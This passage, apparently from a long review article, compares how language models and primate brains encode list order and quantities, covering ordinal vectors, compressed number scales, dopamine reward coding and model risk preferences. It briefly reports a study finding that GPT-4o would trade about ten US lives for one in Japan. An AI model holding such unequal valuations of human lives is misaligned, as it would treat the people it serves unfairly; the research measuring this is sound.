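That support weakens in longer texts. When the researchers inserted filler sentences between the groups, up to 10,000 tokens in total, the lexical mechanism lost influence. The positional signal almost vanished in the first half of the list, except for the first group, but remained stronger in the second half. Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest this may explain the "lost in the middle" effect, in which models use information from the middle of a long prompt poorly.

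### One ordinal vector for many lists

If a model represents "second fact" in the same way in every list, the change in its hidden state from the first fact to the second should work on lists it has never seen. In *The Geometry of Contextual Relations*, Zhou (2026) measured how the hidden state at the end of a prompt changes when the question switches from one fact to another. Zhou averaged this change over many lists to get what the paper calls an ordinal vector, then added it once, at one layer, to the hidden state for a question about a new list of four facts. If the list begins with Petra eating buckwheat and Freya eating amaranth, adding the vector from first to second should make the model say that Petra eats amaranth.

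| Share of intended answers | Qwen2.5 7B | Gemma 3 4B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal vector | 84.1% | 53.9% | 36.2% |
| The new list's own state for the other question | 96.9% | 96.4% | 91.9% |
| Random direction of the same length | 0.01% or less | 0.01% or less | 0.01% or less |

The vector works well in Qwen and much less well in Llama, where it redirected only 14% of answers in short paragraphs with more varied wording. Llama's hidden states may still contain the order, because Llama gave the intended answer 51% of the time when Zhou copied a whole state from a different list instead of adding the average change.

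The vector represents the order of facts rather than the order of names. In "Alice and Bob eat the apple. Carol eats the pear", Carol is the third person but belongs to the second fact. For lists like this, a vector chosen by the order of facts redirected 65% of Qwen's answers, and one chosen by the order of names redirected none. Zhou also used filler to separate order from distance in tokens. Where the two predicted different answers, the models gave the answer predicted by order more often, by 72 percentage points in Qwen, 59 in Gemma and 28 in Llama.

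The planes in the monkeys' prefrontal cortex contain the remembered locations themselves, all added together in one population of neurons. The model's state at the end of the question instead contains mainly an address for the content, which stays in the hidden states of the earlier tokens, where attention can still reach it. A transformer can therefore add a fact to a short list without overwriting the others.

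### Compression of later positions

Zhou found that the addresses get closer together later in the list. On a logarithmic scale, the gap between the second and third positions is 0.58 times the gap between the first and second, and each later gap is smaller than the one before. Gemma's first few gaps are close to this pattern.

| Gap between positions | 1 and 2 | 2 and 3 | 3 and 4 | 4 and 5 | 7 and 8 |
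|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic scale | 1 | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.32 | 0.19 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 1 | 0.62–0.66 | 0.41–0.43 | 0.18–0.20 | 0.13 |

For the last gap in lists of eight, the figure is 0.25 in Llama and 0.44 in Qwen, so Qwen's addresses are much less compressed than they would be on a logarithmic scale. The addresses also spread across several dimensions, so they do not lie on a simple number line.

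The ordinal vector's success follows this spacing. In Qwen, it reached the first fact in 82 to 95% of cases. Success fell towards the middle and rose again at the last fact in eight of the nine combinations of model and list length. A logarithmic scale with nearest-position recall predicts this pattern, and Zhou's explanation also assumes that the model reads the fact whose address is nearest. Within each model, the distance from an address to its nearest neighbour accounted for 82% of the variation in success.

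Zhou compares the result to human recall, but the human curve shows how often people remember an item, while Zhou's shows how reliably an edit reaches it. In a related test with lists of four facts, the unedited models answered at least 97.5% of questions correctly, so a serial-position curve in the hidden states is compatible with almost perfect memory.

Other results also weaken the comparison with animals. If Llama 2 placed its seven boxes on a logarithmic scale, six equal steps from the first box to the seventh would land nearest to boxes 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 7. In the examples Dai and colleagues give, the first two steps reached boxes 2 and 3 and the fourth reached box 5, which is closer to even spacing. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that the bell curve for position is widest in the middle of a list and narrows again towards the end, whereas tuning in the human parietal cortex broadens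 with position. Having only one neighbour can explain better performance on the last item, but not a gradual improvement over several late items. Longer lists may therefore involve a signal for the end of the list that is hardly visible in Zhou's lists of up to eight facts.

The evidence from brains is also weaker for ordinal position than for numerosity. Xie's monkeys remembered at most three items, and the broadening in human premotor cortex is tiny.

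### Architecture or training

In a transformer with causal attention, each token can draw only on itself and earlier tokens, which can explain why a model's addresses encode position from the start of a list. The hidden states for the first three facts are the same whether five more follow or none. When Zhou removed the later facts, the directions between the earlier addresses hardly changed (median cosine 0.99). Distance from the end of the list did not predict the gaps between addresses at all. People, who can look back over a finished list, may also encode position from its end, as Richard Henson assumed in his 1998 Start-End model.

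Causal attention could also compress the later positions. If an attention head spreads its attention equally over a marker at the start of the prompt and all the facts so far, the marker gets 1/2 of the attention after one fact, then 1/3, 1/4 and 1/5 after two, three and four facts. The steps between these shares shrink from 1/6 to 1/12 to 1/20, so a model that reads position from the marker's share would separate early positions better than late ones. Neither Zhou nor Gur-Arieh's group tested for such a head.

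The role of position encoding, which gives a transformer the location of each token, is less clear. The filler experiments show that a model does not rely only on distance in tokens to find a fact in a short list. But models lose early positions in texts of 10,000 tokens, which suggests that distance matters at that scale.

A code for order of mention also requires training. Zhou examined saved versions of OLMo 2 7B, an open model, from different stages of its training. After 5 billion tokens, the change between two questions depended on the people they named, and reversing the order of the facts made almost no difference. By 42 billion tokens, reversing the facts largely reversed the change. The architecture was the same throughout, so it allows such a code but is not enough to produce one. Qwen, Gemma and Llama all use causal attention, yet they compress later positions by very different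 amounts.

Patterns in the training text could contribute to the primacy effect in particular. Zhou cites evidence that people find the first-mentioned participant in a sentence easiest to retrieve. If writers tend to put the most important person or fact first, a model would benefit from keeping that position distinct. Training the same network on lists in which every position is equally likely to matter later would test this. If the first address was still more distinct than the others, the cause would more likely be the architecture.

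## Amounts in goals, rewards and choices

Someone who only has to pick the larger of two amounts can use any number scale that keeps the numbers in order, regardless of its spacing. Spacing matters when they have to average amounts, compare differences between them, or weigh an amount against something else.

Suppose someone can take 150 for certain or gamble on an even chance of 400 or nothing. The gamble pays 200 on average, so a chooser who values amounts in proportion to their size takes it. A chooser who values an amount x at ln(1 + x) takes the sure 150, because its value is 5.02 and the gamble's is half of ln 401, or 3.00. For this chooser, the gamble is worth the same as a certain 19 or so, which is called its certainty equivalent. Much milder compression can also reverse the choice. If value grows as a power of the amount, the chooser prefers the sure 150 for any exponent below about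 0.71.

Compression can also change which of two improvements is chosen. A rise from 2,000 to 2,200 is twice as large as a rise from 10 to 110, but on a logarithmic scale it is about a twenty-fifth as large (0.10 against 2.40).

Taking the sure 150 can be reasonable, since someone with no money may benefit more from the first 150 than from the next 250. Choosing as if larger amounts were compressed therefore does not show that the chooser has a compressed number code.

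### How brains code the size of a reward

Padoa-Schioppa and Assad (2006), in *Neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex encode economic value*, recorded from the orbitofrontal cortex, at the front of the brain above the eyes, while monkeys chose between goods. Neurons there encoded the value of the goods on offer and of the one chosen. The signal did not depend on which side each good appeared on or how the monkey moved.

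Some of these neurons, called offer value cells, respond to the value of one particular good. According to *Optimal coding and neuronal adaptation in economic decisions*, their firing rate rises linearly with that value, so they do not compress it. But the slope depends on the range of values available. Suppose a cell can add up to 50 impulses per second. If the offers run up to 5 drops of juice, each drop adds 10 impulses per second, but if they run up to 10 drops, each adds only 5. In a circuit that compared raw firing rates, each drop would then count for half as much as before.

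The monkeys' preferences did not change in this way when the researchers changed the range, so the decision circuit must correct for the new slope. The brain can therefore encode an amount in a distorted way without distorting the animal's choices.

The cells probably contribute to those choices. *Neural mechanisms of economic choices in mice* cites evidence that moment-to-moment changes in orbitofrontal activity correlate with changes in choice, and that electrical stimulation of the area can bias or disrupt decisions. This causal evidence is stronger than that for most number-selective neurons.

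#### Dopamine and the range on offer

Dopamine neurons in the midbrain signal how much better or worse a reward is than the animal expected. Tobler, Fiorillo and Schultz (2005), in *Adaptive Coding of Reward Value by Dopamine Neurons*, tested how this signal depends on the size of that difference. Two monkeys learned that certain pictures each predicted one of two volumes of juice with equal probability. For one monkey, the smaller volume was always zero and the larger was 0.05, 0.15 or 0.5 ml, depending on the picture. The larger volume produced nearly the same burst of activity in all three cases, although the difference between the actual and expected volumes varied tenfold.

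The other monkey received some juice every time, which helps distinguish between the possible scales. The table shows how far the larger volume is above the midpoint of the two possible volumes on each scale.

| Possible volumes | Linear scale | Logarithmic scale | In standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 or 0.15 ml | 0.05 | 0.55 | 1 |
| 0.15 or 0.50 ml | 0.175 | 0.60 | 1 |
| 0.05 or 0.50 ml | 0.225 | 1.15 | 1 |

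A logarithmic scale predicts similar responses for the first two pairs but a response about twice as large for the third. Tobler and colleagues report that the larger reward always produced the same increase, which fits only the last column. The neurons seem to adjust their sensitivity to match the spread of likely rewards rather than use any fixed number scale.

The same neurons responded differently to the volumes when the juice came without warning, with 43 of 55 responding more to 0.5 ml than to 0.05 ml. The neurons also responded more to pictures that predicted more juice on average, so their responses carried information about the size of a reward before the juice arrived.

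#### Value relative to the alternatives

Other neurons respond to an option according to what else is available. Louie, Grattan and Glimcher (2011), in *Reward-value based gain control*, found this in the monkey lateral intraparietal area, which also contains monotonic number neurons. They describe the calculation as divisive normalisation. In a common form,

response to option i = Vᵢ / (s + sum of the values of all options)

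where Vᵢ is the value of option i and s is a constant. With s = 10, an option worth 20 produces a response of 0.67 on its own and 0.33 beside an option worth 30. Yamada, Louie and colleagues (2018), in *Free choice shapes normalized value signals in medial orbitofrontal cortex*, found the same kind of relative signal when monkeys freely chose between lotteries.

Each extra unit of value adds less to the response along this curve, much as on a compressed number scale. But the compression depends on the other options available, so a researcher who tested only one set of options could mistake it for a fixed scale.

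### Weber's law and risky choices by animals

When two options have the same average, animals often prefer a fixed amount of food to a variable one, but a variable delay to a fixed one. Kacelnik and Abreu (1998), in *Risky Choice and Weber's Law*, proposed that both preferences arise because memory for amounts and delays follows Weber's law.

Rosenström, Wiesner and Houston (2016) set out the model in *Scalar utility theory and proportional processing*. The animal's memory of an amount m has scalar variability, with a standard deviation of γm. The animal recalls one outcome from each option and chooses the one with the larger amount or the shorter delay. Because memories of larger amounts are more spread out, memories of a variable option are skewed, with most below the average and a few far above it. The animal therefore chooses the fixed amount more than half the time. With delays, the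 same skew favours the variable option because smaller values are better.

Bateson and Kacelnik (1995) tested how birds that pecked keys for food responded to variable amounts and variable delays. When the variable option gave three or seven units and the fixed one gave five, the birds weakly avoided the variable option. When the variable option made them wait 2.5 or 60.5 seconds for five units, they strongly preferred it to a fixed wait of about 20 seconds, although its average wait was longer.

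With γ = 0.3, the single-memory model predicts that the birds choose the fixed amount 55% of the time, which fits a weak preference. But it predicts that they choose the variable delay only 51% of the time, and no value of γ can raise this above 75%. This is because the bird recalls the long delay half of the time, and fewer than half of those memories are shorter than its memory of the fixed delay. Explaining a strong preference requires another rule, such as recalling more than one outcome. According to Rosenström and colleagues, Kacelnik and Abreu had reservations about the single memory.

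Rosenström and colleagues also show that the model can predict either risk seeking or risk avoidance, for amounts as well as delays. They discuss an experiment by Shafir and colleagues that offered a choice between a sure 3 and an 80% chance of 4. In the model, an animal with perfect memory recalls 4 from the risky option 80% of the time, so it takes the sure option 20% of the time. An animal that cannot tell 3 from 4 takes the sure option whenever it recalls nothing from the risky one and half of the time otherwise, or 60% of the time overall. People and honeybees did switch from favouring the risky option to avoiding it when the amounts became hard to tell apart.

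In this model, noisy memory can make an animal avoid risk even if it represents amounts on an evenly spaced scale, without diminishing returns. A language model's hidden states have no equivalent noise, and the randomness in sampling an answer does not grow with the amounts in the prompt. So if a language model avoids risk as animals do, the cause is probably different.

### Value signals inside language models

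Reinforcement learning is learning from rewards. Its central quantity is the temporal-difference error:

error = reward + discounted value of the next state − value expected beforehand

Dopamine neurons carry a similar signal. Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2024) looked for one in Llama 3 70B in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*. In each round of a text game, the model went left or right twice and then received a reward. It played 100 games of 30 rounds each, with random moves in the first seven, and often found the best route. A learning rule that uses future rewards predicted its choices better than one that uses only immediate rewards.

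Demircan and colleagues used a trained dictionary to break the hidden states down into features. One feature in the middle layers correlated at 0.58 with the temporal-difference error. Switching this feature off made the model play worse and its choices fit the learning rule less well. Switching off the feature least related to the error did not worsen the fit.

The experiment links an internal reward signal to choices, but it does not show how the signal depends on reward size. Multiplying every reward in the game by ten would test this. A linear signal would grow tenfold, a signal that adapts to the range of rewards would stay the same, and a logarithmic signal would grow, but by less than tenfold.

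Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, use "value" to mean the chance that a model will answer a problem correctly. They could predict this chance from less than 1% of the entries in a hidden state. Setting the top 1% of entries to zero in a single layer reduced a Qwen model's accuracy on mathematics problems from 75.2% to 20.3%, averaged over four layers. With random entries set to zero instead, accuracy was 74.6%. They call these interventions preliminary, partly because the chosen entries may simply be large ones. The reward is either 0 or 1, so the study doesn't test how models represent different amounts of reward.

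The strongest causal evidence comes from choices between tasks. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) asked Gemma 3 27B and Qwen 3.5 122B which of two tasks they would complete. From these choices, they calculated each task's utility, a score for how strongly the model prefers it. A linear probe predicted the utilities of new tasks from the hidden states, with correlations of 0.87 in Gemma and 0.94 in Qwen. In Gemma, shifting one task's hidden states up along the probe's direction and the other's down changed the chance of choosing the first task from about 1% to about 99%. A random direction had no effect.

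This effect is far larger than the effect of pushing a model's hidden states along the magnitude direction while the model compares quantities. But the tasks differed in content rather than amount, so the experiment gives no evidence that the preference direction is related to a number scale.

In *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence* (2026), researchers attached a good or bad activation pattern to one of two meaningless "zones", switched the pattern off, and asked the model to choose a zone. Across seven models, the choices shifted in proportion to the strength of the pattern, even when the visible text was identical. The effect was nearly absent in a model without preference training and appeared when the researchers trained it on preferred and rejected answers. The link between an internal value and a choice may therefore arise later in training than the number code, which models can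 learn from text alone.

### Choices between quantities

*Utility Engineering* (Mazeika and colleagues, 2025) measured how much models value different quantities of the same thing, such as lives saved in a given country. The researchers asked models to choose between pairs of outcomes and fitted a utility to each outcome. For N units of a good, they then used the curve

U(N) = a ln N + b

and report that it often fits very well. They used the curves to work out exchange rates, and concluded that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten lives in the United States for one in Japan.

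The logarithmic fit may partly reflect how researchers infer utilities from choices. The method represents each outcome's utility as a bell curve and predicts a choice from the gap between two averages divided by their combined spread. The accuracy formula for comparing sets of dots has the same form, so both have the same ambiguity. If a model chooses 20 lives over 10 consistently but is less consistent about 1,010 over 1,000, the fit can place the utilities of the larger pair closer together. A linear utility with a spread that grows in proportion to the amount could produce similar choices. Mazeika and colleagues do not compare the logarithm with another curve in their account of the exchange rates.

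Gambles provide a separate check, because a chooser has to average the utilities of the possible outcomes. Mazeika and colleagues also found that larger models' preferences between lotteries followed the expected-utility rule more closely. A model that followed this rule and had logarithmic utility for money would value an even chance of 50 or 150 at about 87, below the average of 100.

#### Points and pain

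In *Can LLMs make trade-offs involving stipulated pain and pleasure states?* (2024), Keeling, Street and colleagues told models to maximise points in a game, but said that the highest-scoring option came with pain or that a lower-scoring one came with pleasure. In at least one version of the game, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Command R+, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini each stopped choosing the highest-scoring option in most of their answers once the pain or pleasure passed a certain intensity. Gemini 1.5 Pro and PaLM 2 avoided pain at every intensity.

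A switching point shows that the stated intensity matters, but not how the model scales it, because pain eventually outweighs a fixed number of points on any scale that keeps intensities in order. Changing the points would be more informative. *Beyond Behavioural Trade-Offs* (Bianco and Shiller, 2026) tested Gemma 2 9B on a version of the game in which the model chooses 1, 2 or 3 and receives that many points, but choosing 3 also causes pain. Avoiding the pain therefore means giving up one point. The table shows how the value of the sacrificed points would change if the researchers multiplied all the scores by ten or added 100 to them.

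| Scores for options 2 and 3 | Linear value | Logarithmic value | Value relative to the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 3 | 1 | 0.41 | 0.5 |
| 20 and 30 | 10 | 0.41 | 0.5 |
| 102 and 103 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.5 |

A model with linear values should tolerate more pain when the scores are ten times as large. A model with logarithmic values should tolerate less pain when every score rises by 100. A model that adapts to the range, as the dopamine neurons do, should tolerate the same amount in both cases.

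Bianco and Shiller instead studied Gemma's internal activations. Their probes predicted the stated intensity of pain, from 1 to 10, fairly well (R² of up to 0.81), but they tested the probes only on the prompts used to fit them. The model almost never chose the painful option, so intensity had little room to affect the choice. Replacing a hidden state in a middle layer with the average state for pain or for pleasure did not change the model's preference between 2 and 3. Pushing the state towards pleasure or pain had a clear effect only when the push was very large. Because this direction separates pleasure from pain rather than mild from severe pain, the role of intensity remains untested.

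#### Numbers of people affected

The format of a quantity can change how strongly it affects a choice. In *Visual Distraction Undermines Moral Reasoning in Vision-Language Models* (2026), models decided whether to sacrifice some people to save others. When the dilemmas were written as text, Qwen3-VL 8B and GPT-4o mini were more willing to act if the ratio of lives saved to lives lost was higher. When the same information came as an image, the ratio had much less effect on their choices, often almost none, but it still affected those of Gemini 2.5 Flash.

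The models could have produced this result by failing to read the numbers from the image, so it does not show that they valued lives differently. The analysis also measured only the ratio, which treats saving two for one and four for two as equivalent. The numbers in each case are equally far apart on a logarithmic scale, but the second case saves one more life overall. Comparing the two cases directly would show whether the models respond to ratios or differences.

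### Risk and the size of the stakes

Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, gave models a choice between a sure amount of money and a gamble that was equally likely to pay 50% or 150% of its average payoff. The average ranged from $10 to $10 million. The researchers varied the sure amount to find each certainty equivalent, then calculated the risk premium, which is how far the certainty equivalent fell below the gamble's average.

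Because the gamble's two payoffs always have the same ratio, a fixed scale predicts a premium of 0% at every stake if it is linear, 6.7% if it is square-root, 13.4% if it is logarithmic and 25% if it follows −1/x.

| Model | Premium at $10 | Premium at $10 million |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | Near 0% | Near 0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Near 0% | Near 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | About 8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | About 5% | About 15% |
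| Claude Opus 5 | About 5% | About 15% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10% | 24% |

Qwen and Llama chose almost as if money had linear value. The other four became more cautious as the stakes rose, which neither a logarithm nor any fixed power of the amount can explain. If existing wealth is counted as part of the outcome, a logarithmic chooser's risk premium does rise with the stakes, but never above 13.4%. At $10 million, Sonnet was almost as cautious as a chooser who values an amount x at −1/x. Mikaelson and colleagues suggest that the models may have learned this pattern from safety training or from people, who also become more cautious at higher stakes.

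The results were closer to linear when the payoffs were abstract tokens. The models chose between a sure amount and an even chance of 20 tokens or nothing. Under ln(1 + x), this gamble is worth 3.6 tokens, so a model that valued tokens this way would have taken every sure amount offered, since the smallest was 5. When the models chose for themselves, all nine had certainty equivalents between 9.1 and 10.4. A risk-neutral model would have a certainty equivalent of about 9.5, because the sure amounts rose in whole tokens and it would switch between 9 and 10.

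Ratings of feelings are much more compressed. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) asked nine models how good or bad it would feel to win or lose between £0.20 and £12, one amount at a time. The ratings followed powers of the amount, with exponents from 0.01 to 0.37. If £0 is given a rating of zero, a sixtyfold increase in the amount multiplies the rating by about 4.5 at the highest exponent and raises it by only 4% at the lowest. Part of the compression may come from fitting every amount onto a limited rating scale. These exponents should not be used to measure how a model values money when it makes choices.

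Exponents estimated from choices depend on the theory used to estimate them. *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models* (2025) mapped Gemma 2 9B's preferences among gambles with three possible outcomes. Neither expected utility theory nor prospect theory, a standard account of how people distort values and probabilities, matched the overall pattern. A curve fitted with either theory could therefore attribute an effect to the amounts when it comes from something else, such as the probabilities.

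### Rewards that arrive later

Choices about delayed rewards involve two quantities that a number code could compress, the amount and the delay. Mazeika and colleagues offered models a choice between $1,000 now and $500 to $30,000 after 1 to 60 months. For each delay, they estimated the later sum that a model valued as highly as $1,000 now. A hyperbolic curve, in which value falls steeply at first and then more slowly, fitted GPT-4o's answers better than an exponential curve, in which value falls by the same proportion every month. Hyperbolic curves also fitted larger models' answers better than smaller models' answers.

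People tend to discount the future hyperbolically too, so models could have copied the pattern. A compressed scale for time could also produce it. If a delay of t months counts as ln(1 + bt) and value falls exponentially with this compressed delay, then

value = e^(−a ln(1 + bt)) = (1 + bt)^(−a)

which is an ordinary hyperbola when a = 1. The shape of the curve alone cannot tell these explanations apart.

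Compressing amounts makes a chooser look more impatient. If a model values money logarithmically and reduces the value of a delayed reward by only 10%, it will choose $1,000 now over any delayed amount below about $2,150, since 0.9 × ln 2,150 is about ln 1,000. A researcher who assumed linear values would conclude that the delay had removed more than half of the reward's value.

One model's explanation of its choice fits the idea that it copies humans. In an example from *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (2025), the model preferred 17 cents in one week to 20 cents in four weeks, but preferred the 20 cents once the earlier payment fell to 16. When asked why, it referred to how "humans tend to value" immediate rewards. An explanation given after a choice is weak evidence of its cause, though, because the model may not have used that reason when it chose.

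### Separating the number code from attitudes to amounts

A language model that chooses as if large amounts were compressed could be using a compressed number code, copying human attitudes from text, or reasoning that extra units bring diminishing returns. No known study has altered a language model's number code and measured the effect on its choices between amounts, so it is unknown whether the code affects these choices.

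The closest work, *Language Models Trained to do Arithmetic Predict Human Risky and Intertemporal Choice* (2024), used embeddings from a model trained on arithmetic to predict people's choices. This can show that the embeddings contain useful information about amounts and probabilities, but not that a language model's own choices depend on how it spaces numbers.

The three explanations do make different predictions.

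| Change to the task | Compressed number code | Copied human attitude | Deliberate diminishing returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give the same sums in cents instead of dollars | Choice can change | Little change expected | No change |
| Keep the numbers but change who benefits | No change | Choice can change | Choice can change |
| Write numbers in words, or move from 999 to 1,000 | Choice may jump | No jump | No jump |
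| State that every unit is equally valuable | Compression remains | Compression may remain | Compression disappears |
| Have the model write out the average payoff | Compression should weaken | Compression may weaken | Compression remains, with a reason |
| Space the magnitudes evenly inside the model | Compression disappears | No change | No change |

#### Changing the units or the beneficiary

Changing units is informative only for some scales. On a purely logarithmic scale, multiplying every amount by 100 leaves the choice unchanged. But a zero payoff requires a different scale, such as ln(1 + x), and then the units matter. Offered a sure $10 or an even chance of $400 or nothing, a chooser with this scale gambles when the amounts are in dollars. When they are in cents, the same chooser values the gamble the same as a sure 199 cents, and so takes the sure 1,000 cents.

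The four models that grew more cautious at higher stakes are good candidates for this test. Expressing the same sums in a smaller unit should make them more cautious if they respond to the size of the numerals, but not if they respond to how much the money is worth. A human control group would help, since people can also react to large numerals and models may have copied that reaction.

When Mikaelson and colleagues tested nine models with tokens, five chose differently depending on who would receive the tokens. Kimi K3's certainty equivalent fell from 9.60 tokens when it chose for itself to 7.76 when it chose for a person, and Claude Opus 5's fell from 9.10 to 7.98. The numbers in the prompts were the same, so a fixed number code cannot explain these differences. Expectations about what people want are a more likely cause.

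*Sparks of Rationality* (2026) provides similar evidence about emotion. The researchers steered models towards fear, either through the prompt or by changing their activations, and found that the value of money became more compressed. The prompt results support an effect of attitude, because the amounts stayed the same. The activation results are harder to interpret, because the added pattern could also have disturbed the models' representation of numbers.

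#### Stating the goal and allowing calculation

Mikaelson and colleagues also tested realistic scenarios in which models often avoided risk. In some, such as one about agricultural policy, the choices changed a great deal when the prompt added that the goal was to maximise a particular quantity. Such an instruction should not affect a compressed number code unless it also prompts the model to calculate. In other scenarios, where a low outcome would close a bridge or lead to the seizure of a bank, models stayed cautious however the researchers worded the prompt. A person who valued every unit equally up to that point might do the same.

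Written reasoning and showing all the sure amounts together each moved older OpenAI models closer to neutral choices. Newer models were more neutral even without these aids. The average certainty equivalent for the 20-token gamble rose from 7.57 in GPT-4.1 to 9.29 in GPT-5.1 and 9.49 in GPT-5.6. Mikaelson and colleagues suggest that newer models calculate the average payoff, which would also explain why their answers hardly depend on wording. In a test of four frontier models, Opus 5 was more cautious and varied more between repeated runs than the other three. Its higher score is a standard deviation and so means it was the least stable, although the paper's text calls it the most stable.

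A model that can do exact arithmetic can calculate an average payoff without relying on a compressed scale. But reasoning can override a learned attitude as well as a learned order, so a shift towards neutrality does not show where the original caution came from. Asking the model to calculate the average and then choose based on the user's interests would help identify the source. If it calculated an average of 200 and still took the sure 150, the choice would reflect an attitude or a judgement about returns, not difficulty with the numbers.

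#### Patching during the choice

The most direct test is to change the model's number code while it chooses. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) describes a suitable format, where each choice ends in a single token that researchers can align across prompts and patch. The paper studies delay and treats value as proportional to the reward, so a test of amounts would need a separate curve for them.

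Replacing the hidden state for 400 with the one for 800 would test only whether the model uses the magnitude, because any chooser should find the gamble more attractive when its top prize doubles. To test whether compression affects the choice, researchers would have to keep the numbers in order and change the spacing between them, for example by moving the states for 0, 150 and 400 so that the distances between them are proportional to the differences between the amounts. If the model then switched from the sure amount to the gamble, the original spacing would have contributed to its caution. Researchers would also have to ask the model about the exact amounts to confirm that it could still read them correctly.

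Researchers could also vary only the amount on offer and measure activity along the preference direction that Gilg and colleagues found. If the number code was equally compressed for dollars and tokens but the preference signal was compressed only for dollars, the difference would have to arise after the model had encoded the number.
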